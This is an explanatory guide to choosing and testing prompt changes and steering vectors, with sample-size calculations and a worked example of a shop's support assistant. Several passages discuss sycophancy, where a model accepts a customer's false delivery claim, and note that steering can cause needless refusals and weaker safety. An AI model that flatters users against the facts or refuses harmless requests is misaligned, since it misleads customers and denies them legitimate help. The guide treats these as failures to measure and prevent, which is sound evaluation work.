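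The next step is to write a plain instruction. Anthropic recommends explaining the reason for a rule, saying what to do instead of what to avoid, and giving a few examples of good output. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it advises developers to replace "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...", because emphatic wording can make these models overuse tools. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* likewise recommends reserving words such as "ALWAYS" for rules with no exceptions.

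Some evidence suggests that direct wording is also more stable. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analyzes 132,000 prompt variations and finds that the prompts least affected by changes in style tend to contain terms from the subject and explicit directions to act. "Decide whether this customer qualifies for a refund under the 30-day policy" has both, unlike "Help with this complaint." This is a correlation, so adding such words to a weak prompt may not make it stable.

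A persona is worth trying only after that, and mainly to change the model's manner. An older Anthropic guide listed "Enhanced accuracy" as a benefit of giving Claude a role, but the role section of the current guide mentions only behavior and tone. OpenAI separates personality (how an assistant sounds) from collaboration style (such as when it asks questions), and warns that neither replaces clear goals. An emotional sentence is the last prompt to try because it has the weakest evidence. Trying one takes little effort, but each extra candidate makes it more likely that the top scorer won by luck, as with the best of eleven sentences.

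Steering is a good choice when a persona keeps fading in long conversations, when someone needs finer control over the strength of an effect than words allow, or when researchers want to find out what causes a behavior.

| Method | Cost | Reversibility | Precision | Side effects to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | Minutes to write, a few tokens per request | Delete the text | Names the target, but only in words | Conflicts with other rules |
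| Persona instruction | Similar, plus tests of names and other details | Delete the text | Fair for manner, poor for accuracy | Broken rules, unwanted traits, refusals in character |
| Emotional sentence | Similar to a plain instruction | Delete the text | Poor, since it rarely names the result | Distraction, replies to the emotion, longer answers |
| Steering | Model weights, example texts, a search over layers and strengths | Set α to 0 | Continuous strength, but the direction may include other traits | Incoherent text, needless refusals, weaker safety, sycophancy |

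Every method takes more work when the model changes. If the description of a technique names a specific model, Anthropic advises developers to treat the technique as measured on that model only and to retest it before using it on another. Developers may be able to reuse a prompt after retesting it, but they generally have to rebuild a steering vector.

### Testing a prompt change

A test needs at least three conditions: the current prompt, the current prompt with the new sentence, and the current prompt with a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place. The shop's neutral sentence might be "Our warehouse is on the north side of town." Comparing the new sentence with the current prompt shows whether the change helps, and comparing it with the neutral sentence shows whether its meaning matters. Some published studies omit even the unchanged prompt. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed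 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and found several without a no-persona condition.

An evaluation should test several paraphrases of the new sentence and average the results. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study with more than 6.5 million test instances, 20 models and 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing the prompt changed which models ranked highest. It also reports a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

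Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and traced much of the variation to rigid scoring methods that reject correct answers worded differently from the reference. A program that looks for "14 days" would mark "two weeks" wrong, and a new prompt that produced "14 days" would seem to make the model more accurate. It's a good idea to read some of the answers the program marked wrong before crediting or blaming a prompt.

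Each question should also get several answers. Google advises running a test several times with the same configuration and warns, "Don't be tricked by small samples or noise."

Setting the temperature to zero makes answers more repeatable, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it. A question the model gets right 60% of the time may become one it always gets right, and one it gets right 40% of the time may become one it always gets wrong. The score then varies less between runs but more with the choice of questions, and repeating the same questions can't reduce that variation. Google also recommends leaving Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1.0, since lower values can cause looping or worse performance.

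Repeating each question reduces the variance of the average score only up to a point. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number cuts it by more than two-thirds. After a few repeats, adding questions helps more than adding answers per question.

Repeats also show how consistent a model is. When Meincke and colleagues required a correct answer in all 100 repeats of a question, GPT-4o did barely better than guessing in most conditions. The shop sends each customer one letter, so it should look at the average error rate and at which complaints often get faulty drafts. It shouldn't count a complaint as solved because most of its 25 drafts were right.

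Finally, the shop should run the winning prompt once on held-out complaints. If it revises the prompt after seeing the result, it needs to do the final test of the new version on new complaints.

### How many questions a test needs

The required number of questions is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the gain the test should detect, and V is the variance of the difference between the two scores on one question. The 1.96 corresponds to significance at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. With 80% power, the test detects a real gain of size δ 80% of the time. The square of the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 is 7.84.

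Suppose the shop's model gets 70% of refund decisions right and the shop wants to detect a gain of two percentage points. If each prompt gets separate questions, each score has a variance of about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so V is 0.42. The shop then needs

n = 7.84 × 0.42 / 0.02² ≈ 8,200 questions per prompt.

If the shop tests both prompts on the same questions, only the answers that switch between right and wrong show which prompt is better. If 6% switch, V is about 0.06 and n falls to about 1,200. Of those questions, 72 would switch, typically 48 from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong, for a net gain of 24, or 2%.

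The saving depends on how often the prompts disagree. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), 35 of 200 questions switched between two versions of a system, so the smallest difference the test could reliably detect was 8.3 points. At that rate, the shop would need about 3,400 questions to detect a two-point difference, so it should first measure its own rate in a small trial.

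Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models and found that testing both models on the same questions typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. Two prompts for one model probably agree more often than two models do, so the reduction should usually be larger when comparing prompts. Kotawala also warns about a common mistake with sample-size calculators. Comparing accuracies of 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between the scores, takes 1,028 shared questions. Multiplying the per-group figure from three of five tools by 1 minus the correlation gives only 515, about half the number needed.

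Many benchmarks are small by this standard. GPQA Diamond, which the Wharton group used to test tips and threats, has 198 questions. If 6% of them switch between right and wrong when the prompt changes, the benchmark can reliably detect only a gain of 4.9 points or more. A real two-point gain would produce about 12 switches, perhaps eight for the new prompt and four against. Twelve flips of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 39% of the time. The benchmark would detect a two-point gain only about one time in five.

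Repeating each question helps only to a limited extent. Miller also gives an example with 198 questions, in which collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller uses a variance of 1/9, but the example's assumptions give 1/12. With the correct value, the figures are 12.9 and 6.8, and even unlimited repeats would only reduce the difference to 5.7.

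Testing several prompts requires a stricter significance level. At the 1% level, *PolyRoute* (2026) replaces the factor of 2.80 with 3.42, which raises the number of questions the shop needs from 1,200 to about 1,750. Related questions, such as ten versions of the same broken-kettle complaint, also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller found that accounting for such groups could triple the standard error.

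### Testing a steering vector

Steering vectors need all of these tests and some additional ones. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven moved the model in the intended direction on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual examples. A test should therefore report how many answers moved in the wrong direction as well as the average change.

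Before steering a model, an engineer can check the training examples for some signs that steering may be unreliable. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of two-option questions with Llama 2 7B and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. If two pairs of examples give differences of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), their average, (1, 0), represents both well. If they give (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which is 45° from each.

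Braun also found that steering worked better when the positive and negative activations were well separated along the vector. Bas and Novak found no link between separation and success, but they measured the difference between averages without accounting for spread. Two groups whose averages are 2 apart hardly overlap if each has a standard deviation of 0.5, but mostly overlap if each has a standard deviation of 5. This could explain why the studies disagree, although they also used different models and behaviors.

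To show that the direction matters, the engineer should compare it with several random vectors of the same length, added at the same layers. A stricter control uses the original examples but randomly swaps which one in each pair counts as positive. With few examples, the swaps may not cancel out, leaving some of the target direction in the control. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines how much remains in a control of this kind.

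The engineer should then try a range of strengths in both directions, including zero. At each strength, they should measure the target behavior, coherence, general ability, and refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. A good benchmark score doesn't replace these checks. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench measures side effects only on fluency and instruction following. As with prompts, the engineer should test the final choice of layer and strength once on held-out data.

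### Making a support assistant warmer

Suppose customers find the shop's letters cold. The goal is a warmer tone, and the main risk is sycophancy, since the model might sound kinder by agreeing with a customer that the courier dropped the kettle. The shop uses a hosted model, so it can only test prompts.

The shop writes a plain instruction, "Acknowledge the customer's problem first and explain the decision kindly," and a persona, "You are a warm, patient member of our support team." It prepares three paraphrases of each and a neutral sentence. OpenAI's sample personality for a steady assistant is patient but also told to be "candid but constructive" when disagreeing. The shop wants the same combination, so it adds one rule to every condition, including the baseline: "If the delivery record contradicts the customer, say so politely." Adding the rule only to the warm prompts would hide any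 sycophancy that the warmth caused.

The test uses old complaints, some where the record contradicts the customer and some where it supports them. The second group catches a model that contradicts every customer, which would look perfectly honest on the first group alone.

Another model rates each letter's warmth from 1 to 5 without information about which prompt produced it. Anthropic suggests this kind of scale for replies to angry customers. It recommends grading with a different model from the one that wrote the replies, although its sample code uses the same model for both. Staff also rate 50 of the letters to see whether their ratings match the model's. To check for sycophancy, they compare each letter's claims with the delivery record and ignore its tone.

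Before the final test, the shop writes down what counts as success:

- Average warmth rises by at least 0.5 points over both the current prompt and the neutral sentence.
- The share of letters that accept a false claim rises by less than 3 percentage points, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.
- Refund decisions meet the same 3-point limit on errors.

Finding "no significant increase" in sycophancy would not be enough, because a very small test would rarely detect a real one. If 6% of letters switch and the true change is zero, the earlier formula with δ = 0.03 gives a required sample of about 520 letters with false claims.

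Suppose the plain instruction does best in development. On 600 held-out letters with false claims, the current prompt accepts 60 and the new one accepts 63, with the decision changing on 35 letters. The increase is 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to +2.4, so it stays within the limit. If warmth also rose from 3.1 to 3.8 and refund decisions did not get worse, the shop should adopt the instruction. If the new prompt instead accepted 84 false claims, an increase of 4 points, the shop should reject it however warm its replies were.

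A small shop may not have 600 suitable complaints. With a limit of 5 points, it would need only about 190, but it should then have someone check letters about disputed deliveries before sending them.

If no prompt makes the letters warm enough, the shop should add a few example letters before it considers steering. Bas and Novak found sycophancy among the easiest behaviors to increase by steering, so a warmth vector that overlaps with sycophancy could do harm even at a modest strength. An engineer with an open model could subtract the overlap. For example, if the warmth vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the sycophancy vector is (1, 0), subtracting the overlap leaves (0, 0.8). The engineer would still need to repeat the false-claim test, because later layers could turn the remaining vector into agreement.

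### When reading activations would help

Reading activations would add little here, because staff can already tell whether a letter accepts a false claim by checking it against the delivery record. It could help when there is no such record, or when failures are too rare for staff to find by reading letters at random.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 letters are sycophantic and staff have time to read 500. A random selection would contain about five sycophantic ones. If the 500 letters with the highest readings on a sycophancy vector contained 30, the readings would be useful, provided that a second model reading only the text couldn't find as many. The shop should make this comparison on letters that weren't used to build the vector.

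Readings can also help during development. If a warmer prompt raises the sycophancy reading but the model still corrects false claims in its letters, the shop should try harder cases, such as a customer who insists three times. The higher reading alone isn't a reason to reject the prompt. In Usman's small experiment, the message that changed the activations most did not produce the most shortcuts.
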